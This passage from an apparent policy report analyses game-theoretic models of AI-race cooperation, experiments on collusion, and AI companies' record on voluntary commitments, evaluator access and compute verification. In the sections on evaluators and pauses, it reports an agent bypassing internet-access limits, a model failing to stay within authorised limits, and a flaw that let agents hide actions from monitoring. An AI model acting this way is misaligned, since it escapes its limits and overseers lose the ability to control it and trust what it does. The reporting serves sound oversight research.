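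Cooperation also depends on whether the group punishes only the cheat or everyone. In the model at the start of this section, all developers suffer when one is caught, and nobody accuses an honest developer by mistake. Suppose instead that monitors wrongly accuse each honest developer with probability 2% in each period. The chance of at least one false accusation per period is 4% with two developers, 11% with six and 33% with twenty. If a group of twenty abandoned its rule after any accusation, the rule would last about three periods on average. The group could require more evidence before abandoning the rule, but then each member's conduct would be less likely to decide whether the rule survived. According to Wolitzky, when rewards and punishments fall on the whole group and monitoring is noisy, the patience required for cooperation rises almost exponentially with the number of players,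 which he considers extremely restrictive. A large group that wants to rely on reciprocity therefore needs a way to punish one member alone, but American antitrust law makes that risky, as the earlier discussion of boycotts explained.

### The cost of watching everyone

Monitoring members costs money even when it works. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities. It treats having few labs as an enforcement mechanism in itself, since each lab can identify potential partners and observe violations. But every deal still has to be set up and verified. If each pair of developers verified its own agreement, 2 developers would need 1 arrangement, 6 would need 15, and 20 would need 190. With a central inspectorate, 20 developers would need only 20 arrangements, one for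 each developer.

Economists use the same reasoning to explain why law takes over from informal sanctions. According to *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms*, small networks of traders can keep each other honest, but the marginal cost of monitoring and communication rises as the network grows. Eventually a formal legal system becomes more efficient, despite the fixed cost of making laws and building the institutions to enforce them.

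A community can also grow by dividing into smaller groups. Dixit's *Two-Tier Market Institutions* considers a market made of small groups, each with a monitor that detects cheating within the group and informs the other groups' monitors. It examines when this arrangement can overcome the limits on the size of self-governing communities. For AI, national regulators might watch the developers in their own countries and warn each other about violations. Regulators would have to be willing to report their own countries' companies to a rival state, which traders' monitors do not have to do.

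Moving to formal enforcement may weaken informal enforcement. In Masten and Prufer's (2014) model, community sanctions allow people to cooperate in a wider range of dealings than courts alone could support, but the existence of courts makes community enforcement less effective. Developers might similarly stop criticising each other's safety practices if they thought that was now a regulator's job. A law that covered only some of the shared rules could then worsen compliance with the others.

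### When one failure is enough

Adding developers would raise the chance that at least one breaks the rule, even if no developer's incentives changed. If each developer independently keeps the rule with probability 0.95, the probability that all of them keep it is 0.74 for six developers and 0.36 for twenty. For the probability that all twenty keep it to reach 0.95, each would have to keep it with probability 0.997.

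These figures are probably too pessimistic, because developers do not act independently. They watch the same competitors and worry about the same politicians, so they tend to comply or defect together. If they always made the same choice, the probability that all complied would stay at 0.95 however many there were. The calculation matters most for rules that a single violation can defeat, such as a rule against releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons. It matters less for a rule that protects users' data, because most users are still protected if nineteen of twenty developers obey it.

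A shared danger can also make cooperation easier. In another invented example, two developers each earn 10 if both are careful. If only one is careless, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 200. Otherwise, the careless developer earns 30 and the other earns nothing. Being careless while the other is careful therefore has an expected payoff of −16, compared with 10 for being careful, so a developer that trusts its rival to be careful will be careful too, even though nobody would punish it for carelessness.

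If its rival is going to be careless, a developer expects −40 from being careful and −28 from being careless too. This assumes that a second careless developer does not add to the risk and that the two would split the prize. Overall, a developer should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that its rival will be careful.

Larger groups make this kind of trust harder. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and any careless member has the same effect as the careless rival. Each developer should be careful only if it thinks there is at least a 32% chance that all the others will be. In a group of six, it must therefore believe that each of the other five is at least 79% likely to be careful, and in a group of twenty the figure rises to 94%. The risk of a shared catastrophe removes the need for punishment only when developers are very confident that the others will be careful, so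 reassurance becomes more valuable as the group grows.

### Races with a finishing line

Reciprocity depends on developers competing again. In the repeated game, d can also stand for the chance that competition continues. Two developers that are certain to catch each other cheating can sustain the rule only if d is at least 0.5. If the first developer to build a very powerful system would end the competition for good, rivals could not punish a winner whose cheating they discovered afterwards, so reciprocity would fail even between two developers. Self-regulation therefore has as one of its most important assumptions that AI development is a race without a finish line, as Askell and colleagues hope.

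*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability varies at random between 0 and μ, so a high μ means that capability matters more than risk-taking. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At e = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

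When none of the n teams knows how capable it or any other team is, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 83% for six and 95% for twenty. A team that cuts its safety a little raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. The extra risk hurts it only if it would have won anyway, which becomes less likely as teams are added, so each team has less reason to be cautious.

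The effect can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to about 1.3% when μ is 5. In the second case, only low-capability teams take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reducing the number of teams usually helps, and suggest encouraging teams to merge.

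Armstrong and colleagues also find that information can be harmful. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if every team knows every team's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. OpenAI's idea of a common measure of progress might therefore make a final sprint more reckless. Information about whether rivals obey a rule does not have the same drawback, but the model does not include it. Each team in the model makes only one choice and cannot make promises, so the model describes what happens without cooperation and offers little evidence about how well an agreement would hold.

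Even when a race has an end, a developer that breaks the rules can still be punished if someone can slow it down before it wins. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models this possibility. Two developers race through about 100 rounds for a large prize. Safe development costs more and is slower. Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but a developer that wins this way may suffer a setback and lose everything. Before the race starts, the two can agree to develop safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down.

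Han's group simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, rather than working out what perfectly rational players would do. Without promises or punishment, and with a speed advantage of 1.5, unsafe development spreads when the chance of a setback is between 33% and 78%, even though safe development would be better for the group. With voluntary promises and punishment, many developers in part of this range make a promise, keep it if the other side has also promised, and punish anyone who breaks theirs. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that promise and then cheat survive in the population. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation as one remedy.

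The model deliberately leaves out punishment for developers that decline to promise. When the chance of a setback is below 33%, the group does better in the model if everyone takes the risk, and punishing all unsafe development would hold back useful innovation. But a setback in the model ruins only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster could also hurt the public and every other developer, as many of the shared AI rules assume, taking risks would look much worse for the group, and leaving non-signatories alone would be harder to defend.

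The population of 100 is also weaker evidence about the effect of numbers than it seems, because each race has only two competitors. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) had already defined a race between many teams. Han and colleagues expect a larger version to lead to the same broad conclusions, but they leave promises among many developers to future work. In their model, a promise takes effect only if all the parties agree, so if twenty developers used the same rule, one refusal would leave the other nineteen free of any commitment.

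Cooperation may also depend on who influences whom. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the conflict between private and shared interests shrinks considerably when a few participants have many connections and most have few. The AI industry has roughly this structure, with many companies imitating a handful of prominent ones. A growing number of followers may therefore weaken cooperation less than the simpler models suggest.

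### Strict penalties and the willingness to join

All these models take a group that has already formed, or let developers stay out without losing anything. Governments negotiating a treaty have to persuade others to join, and cannot rely on an outside authority to enforce it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, analyses such agreements with two models. In the first, the number of members, the terms and the behaviour of non-members depend on each other. The second is a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate, so they cannot credibly threaten to abandon cooperation for ever. Barrett concludes from both that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

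A simplified example shows why. Suppose each country that holds back loses 10 by doing so and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If three countries held back together, each would end up 1 worse off, so they would not do it. If four did, each would end up 2 better off, and none would leave, because the other three would then stop holding back. A fifth country would gain 12 by staying out and only 5 by joining, so it stays out. The agreement therefore has four members whether there are six countries or twenty, and it achieves two-thirds of what full cooperation would among six countries but only a fifth among twenty.

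Penalties for members of an inspection scheme can drive them away, although penalties for non-members could bring more countries in. Suppose membership is worth 5 to a developer, perhaps because members can buy chips. Following the rules costs 2, and secretly breaking them avoids that cost and brings in another 4. Inspectors fine half of all cheats, but they also wrongly fine 5% of honest members. The fine must then be at least about 13 to deter cheating and at most 60 to keep honest developers in. If inspectors wrongly fined 20% of honest members, no fine would do both, because it would have to be at least 20 to deter cheating and at most 15 to keep honest developers in.

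Accurate inspections are therefore better than heavy fines for a scheme that developers can refuse to join. Under national law, heavy fines are less likely to drive developers away, since they can escape the law only by leaving the country or its market. A voluntary scheme can also sustain stricter penalties as it grows if each new member makes membership more valuable, as with the certification of countries.

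In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions could do this, but he warns that powerful ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases. Governments could take a similar approach to AI, for example with one agreement on securing model weights and another on very large training runs. Each would need only the developers and states relevant to that danger, which could be far fewer than would have to sign a general treaty.

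### Experiments with groups of different sizes

The clearest experimental evidence comes from studies of collusion. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Firms earn most if they all hold back, but each can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. The temptation to cheat is similar for AI developers, even though the public may want their restraint to succeed and customers would prefer collusion to fail.

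Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones on markets of two, three, four and five firms under otherwise similar conditions. Two firms sometimes colluded. Three firms usually produced about as much as theory predicts when each firm pursues its own profit. Groups of four or five firms never colluded and typically produced at least that much.

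In the standard textbook model of such a market, full collusion would raise each firm's profit by 80% with five firms but by only 12.5% with two. But a firm that then cheats on the others for one round raises its profit by the same percentage again, and in the experiments the temptation to cheat seems to have outweighed the gains from colluding.

Other experiments mostly had similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* lists several, including one by Fonseca and colleagues in which output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and then to two. Waichman and colleagues found more collusion with two firms than with three, though the difference was not significant when the participants were managers. Both studies found these differences when participants could not communicate. Roux and Thöni confirmed that two firms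 collude more than four in treatments where firms could not punish each other. Pairs and trios have also learned to collude over 1,200 rounds, after competing fiercely for the first 25 to 50, so short experiments may understate how much patient companies can collude.

AI developers are better placed to cooperate than the participants in these experiments, because they can talk, publish promises and admit auditors. The experiments are most relevant to a purely informal understanding, in which each developer slows down and hopes the others will too. Three or four companies may already be too many for such an understanding to hold.

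Studies of public goods suggest that divisions within a group can matter as much as its size. Wolitzky describes Miguel and Gugerty's study of schools and wells in rural western Kenya. Ethnically diverse areas had lower school funding and worse-maintained wells, and school committee minutes recorded fewer sanctions against parents who did not pay. Miguel and Gugerty think people could put pressure on members of their own group but not on others. In a laboratory experiment in Kampala by Habyarimana and colleagues, people were more generous to members of their own ethnic group only when the recipient could see who they were. They behaved similarly in a game where a third party could punish them, which suggests that they feared punishment more than they favoured their own group. This supports the worry that an AI agreement between developers in the United States and China, which are rivals,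 would be harder to enforce informally than one of the same size within either country.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people recruited online played a game designed to resemble an AI race. In each round they chose between safe and unsafe development, and could see each other's previous choice and progress. The experimenters set the maximum risk of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and reports that people behaved much the same at 60% and 90%. Their later choices were linked instead to what the opponent had just done, whether they were ahead or behind, and how they had played the first round. These links come from exploratory analysis, so they need confirming. If people do take more risks when they are behind, the number of developers could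 matter, because a race of two has at most one developer behind while a race of twenty can have nineteen.

Pham and colleagues extended the game to as many as five players but replaced the people with large language models, so their results are better evidence about language models than about the companies that make them. Safe development moved a player forward by 1 per round and unsafe development by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, and the leader won 100 unless it suffered a setback. Across the seven models tested, unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the pattern differed from one model to another. The models could often recall the rules but were weak at keeping track of the race and calculating expected payoffs, and some changed their choices when the same game was described differently.

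### What would settle the question for AI

The best evidence would be a record of how well the same companies kept the same rule before and after others joined them. Scores for individual companies' compliance are a start, but the number of developers has grown at the same time as models have become more capable and governments more alarmed, so a fall in compliance could have several causes. Researchers could separate these causes better by comparing compliance across different rules. If having more developers weakens reciprocity, compliance should fall most where a company gains a lot by cheating and rivals cannot see it, and least where the company would follow the rule anyway, as with guarding its own model weights.

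They would also need to know how long rivals take to discover a violation and how they respond. If OpenAI kept testing its own models after learning that a small competitor had skipped a test, the chain of retaliation in the repeated game would be a poor description of the industry. If OpenAI instead skipped its next test and blamed the competitor, that would be a reason to worry about every new entrant.

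Researchers could test the arithmetic more directly by randomly assigning people to races of two, six or twenty players. Some groups would rely only on each other, and others would face an inspector with either a fixed number of checks or a number that grew with the group. If the theory is right, cooperation should fall sharply with group size where there is no inspector, fall more slowly where the number of checks is fixed, and stay steady where it grows. Adding one player who always cheats would show whether the others would keep cooperating or all start racing.

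## Whether AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Most of the work that AI companies promise to do happens out of public view, so the most detailed study of their record scores them on what they have published about it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues examined the 16 companies that accepted the 2023 White House commitments, using documents available by 31 December 2024. On average, these documents showed that a company had done about half of what it promised.

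### The White House scores

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point only if its own publications contained enough evidence, so leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

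OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The scores fell with each round of signatures:

| Signed | Companies | Time until the cut-off | Average score | Average of all signatories so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 17 months | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 15 months | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 5 months | 13.3% | 53.3% |

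The individual scores printed for the second group average only 42.9%, probably because Adobe's score is misprinted as 36.7%. If it were 50%, the individual scores would match both the group's average and the overall one.

This study is poor evidence that later signatories scored lower because cooperation weakens as a group grows, although that would produce the same pattern. It scored each company once, so it cannot show whether the first seven became less careful after others joined. The two groups also contain different kinds of companies. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, and had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, no better than the lowest scorers in the second group. Some later signatories mostly do not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applies to them.

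The last column of the table shows that the average fell from 69% to 53% as the list of companies grew, which would have happened even if no company had changed its behaviour. A government that keeps adding signatories to a voluntary agreement may therefore learn less and less about a company from its signature.

Scores also varied widely between commitments. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of them make no such models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 83.9%. Companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. They did worst on guarding model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The average for that commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure can't be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds,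 so the average could be at most 21%.

The score for model weights also illustrates the study's main limitation, which is that a company can score low for not showing that it keeps a promise, even if it does keep it. Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, so eleven of them are unlikely to have done nothing. They probably just did not describe their security in public, partly because doing so could help a thief. They had not promised to describe it, since only one of the eight commitments requires public reporting.

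In other respects the scoring was generous. Companies got credit for a useful step even when they were also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies disclosed most where disclosure helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave a federal institute access to their models for testing. This fits the expectation that companies keep the promises that suit them, but the study cannot show how much they would have done without any promise. Wang and colleagues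 suggest that, within about six months of signing, companies report what they did to meet each commitment, especially what they changed.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks before the French summit of February 2025. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. Nine of the 20 signatories therefore had no published framework around the deadline, although four of the 20 had joined only in February.

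By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia's framework to its count, bringing the total to twelve. The eight signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). Frameworks published since then are weaker evidence of whether companies keep voluntary commitments, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

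Some of the published frameworks omit parts of what the companies promised at Seoul. Three of the elements that METR compared across the twelve policies correspond closely to the core of the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous abilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Only six policies had all three, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company. Cohere's had none. By this count, fewer than a third of the signatories had a published policy that covered the central promise a year and a half after they first made it.

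Even under these policies, companies can avoid keeping the promise. In its early 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". If Meta decided that adequate security cost too much, it could leave a model poorly protected and still claim to have followed the framework.

### Promises that depend on rivals

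Some frameworks make a company's restraint depend on what other companies do. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry but warns that its own adoption of them "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

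Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

These clauses are a one-sided form of reciprocity. They let a company relax its rules in response to a less careful rival but do not oblige it to tighten them when a rival becomes more careful. The threat to relax the rules does not deter a company that never valued its rivals' restraint. If such a company releases a dangerous system, OpenAI and others may relax their own rules in response, and the public then faces several less careful companies instead of one.

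The problem grows with the number of developers, because any one of them can trigger the clause. Suppose each rival has a 5% chance per year of releasing a risky system without proper safeguards. A company with five rivals then has a 23% chance each year of being allowed to relax its rules, and one with nineteen rivals has a 62% chance.

Such clauses are reasonable to defend, since restraint achieves little once an equally dangerous model is on sale. Stating the exception in advance is also more honest than promising an unconditional halt and abandoning it under pressure. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain the change publicly, so a company can rewrite its framework without breaking the commitment. If a company released a model whose risks exceeded its own threshold because a rival was close behind, that would be much harder to reconcile with the commitment.

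Anthropic's new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports, which outsiders can examine. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on the risks of automating AI research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public text. Such reviews give the company a reason to correct its claims, but they can't replace a commitment to stop.

### What the evaluator pledges produced

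Companies had given outside evaluators access to their models before Amodei and Altman promised in September to give outsiders nearly the same access as an employee. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including records of the models' unedited reasoning. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The companies agreed to this months before the political pressure of the autumn, which supports the view that they sometimes accept outside checks without an immediate threat of legislation.

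From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI. CNA reported in October that the researchers had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for its coding agents to get round security restrictions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards in use, but they did not verify the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that the company could redact. The evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

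Anthropic was the first to act on the September pledge. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company equipment, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October. They had roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except that they could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require certain narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

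Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open.

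OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

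| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; they could not disclose redactions |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams see, except customer data, privileged material and model architecture | Their own findings; Anthropic may require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
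| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | Selected models, training data and records, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

### Whether this is employee-like access

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. An evaluator with employee-like access could follow a suspicion from one project to another, but OpenAI's assessors get access to only some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge,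 which he takes as a sign that the company is retreating from that pledge.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may widen access later. It is also giving the assessors access to non-public material, including unreleased models and records of their training. But a company can control a set of separate projects more easily than a permanent presence, because it agrees to each topic in advance.

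Another weakness is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against a careless remark, but it could also keep the most useful evidence out of a report, since employees often know about a problem before anyone has written it down.

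Anthropic has come closer to its pledge, though six people are few for a company of its size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares them to bank supervisors, but Krell points out that bank supervisors work in teams, with decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the material they receive and to leave some of it unreviewed. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that all frontier developers would do the same.

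The companies also choose who evaluates them. METR takes no payment for its work, but the developers give it access and free use of their models, and it would lose both if they stopped inviting it. Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, although Goodfire reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion.

### METR's November report on Anthropic

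The most informative test of outside access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment began before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded team's work. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed around 15 key staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models.

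METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that scores on Anthropic's index of test results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thought most of the current acceleration probably came from using AI to do the research.

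Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure for their own work. Those who used its best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The two figures measure different things, since people can do their own tasks much faster while the company still has to wait for experiments to finish. But the gap shows why an outside review of the underlying data is more useful than a staff survey.

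METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report of August with the fuller private version. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the figure just below 2 but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic's public statement was probably accurate, and in the private report the company considered its central estimate more likely to be too high than too low. Still, readers of the public version would have thought the company was further from doubling its pace than it was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development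 Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for an early warning about automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can disagree in public, but Anthropic makes the final decision about its own thresholds.

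The public could check very little of METR's work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. "The public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", METR wrote. The terms of this study let Anthropic redact anything not already public, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team, so the redactions do not show that it has broken its October agreement.

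Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check. He defended them, saying the missing details were commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster". Both reasons are plausible, but if the same redaction protects the public and the company's profits, an outsider cannot tell which reason decided it. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, which would let someone other than the company judge the redactions without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

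METR published conclusions that differed from Anthropic's, and Anthropic let it say that evidence was missing. But the main finding was not commercially damaging. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors may well have liked to hear that it was improving its models twice as fast as before. A report that Anthropic's security had failed, or that it had ignored a danger, would be a better test of whether it tolerates unfavorable findings.

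### Pauses and delays

Stopping work burdens a company far more than admitting evaluators does, and some companies have done it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training bypassed limits on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after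 internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic also announced in August that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It disclosed a separate six-week delay, to protect a new model's weights, in its prospectus.

These acts support the case for voluntary commitments, because no statute required them and they probably slowed the companies relative to their rivals. The shelved release is the most impressive. OpenAI found a problem in a model it was about to sell and held the model back, which is close to what signatories agreed to do in the Seoul text. But OpenAI already had a leading model on the market, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

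Most of the pauses followed security failures, which gave the companies reasons to stop besides their commitments. If an agent escaped again, the company could face lawsuits, an angry government and the loss of business customers. It is therefore hard to know whether a company would also stop because a test result crossed a threshold in its framework, before anything had gone wrong in public. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, since the company used the time to guard against a theft that had not happened, though it was protecting its own property as well as the public.

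There is little sign that one company's pause led another to slow down. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one internal model in August or September and another in September or October, around the time of OpenAI's broader pause. Neither company had promised to match the other's pauses, so this broke no commitment, but it suggests that each was responding mainly to its own problems. METR estimates that in October, a month after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was still improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei had made the slowdown conditional on an agreement between developers, which they had not reached.

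### The evidence still missing

Researchers could score the same 16 companies again on the same 30 indicators. If the first signatories' overall scores had fallen as more developers entered the market, but their scores on promises that help sales had not, that would be better evidence of how the number of developers affects compliance than the present gap between early and late signatories. Researchers should also use old documents to score what the companies did before July 2023, to separate the effect of signing from ordinary business practice. Evaluators inside the companies could check a sample of the answers, so that a firm with good security is not marked down for publishing little.

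Apollo's two reports on OpenAI should show how their agreement works in practice, including whether OpenAI refused to confirm what its employees said and how many questions Apollo had to leave open. Anthropic's arrangement with METR will be tested when METR's embedded team finds something embarrassing. If the finding is published promptly and Anthropic redacts only material in the agreed categories, that will show that the arrangement can bring embarrassing findings to light, which the November report could not show.

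The best evidence would come from models that crossed a company's own danger threshold. For each one, investigators would need to know when managers learned of the result, which safeguards were missing, how close the nearest rival was, and what the company did next. If companies stopped even when a rival was weeks behind, that would strongly support the case for voluntary commitments. Companies would have to record the cases in which they went ahead as well as those in which they stopped, because they have every reason to publicise only the cases in which they stopped.

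## Whether violations can be detected across companies and countries

An evaluator inside one company cannot see what happens at another. To detect violations by a foreign government, or by a developer that has not let evaluators in, inspectors need evidence that the violator cannot easily withhold. Most proposals rely on evidence from AI chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them for weeks, they use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make them.

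The main method is compute accounting, which means checking that all large-scale compute goes to declared, permitted work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the basic procedure. Each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors test whether the register is true. The data centre then shows that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation.

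Suppose a rule forbids any training run above 10^26 operations. If a chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that capacity, a run at that limit takes about 69 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of them were used, the other 44 million are too few for a forbidden run. If they can confirm only 90%, the remaining 88 million are enough.

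| Step | What it proves | Secret at risk | Protection | Does it work with present hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and data centres | Nothing alone, but it gives inspectors a claim to test | How much compute a company or army has | Only the inspectorate sees the declaration | Yes |
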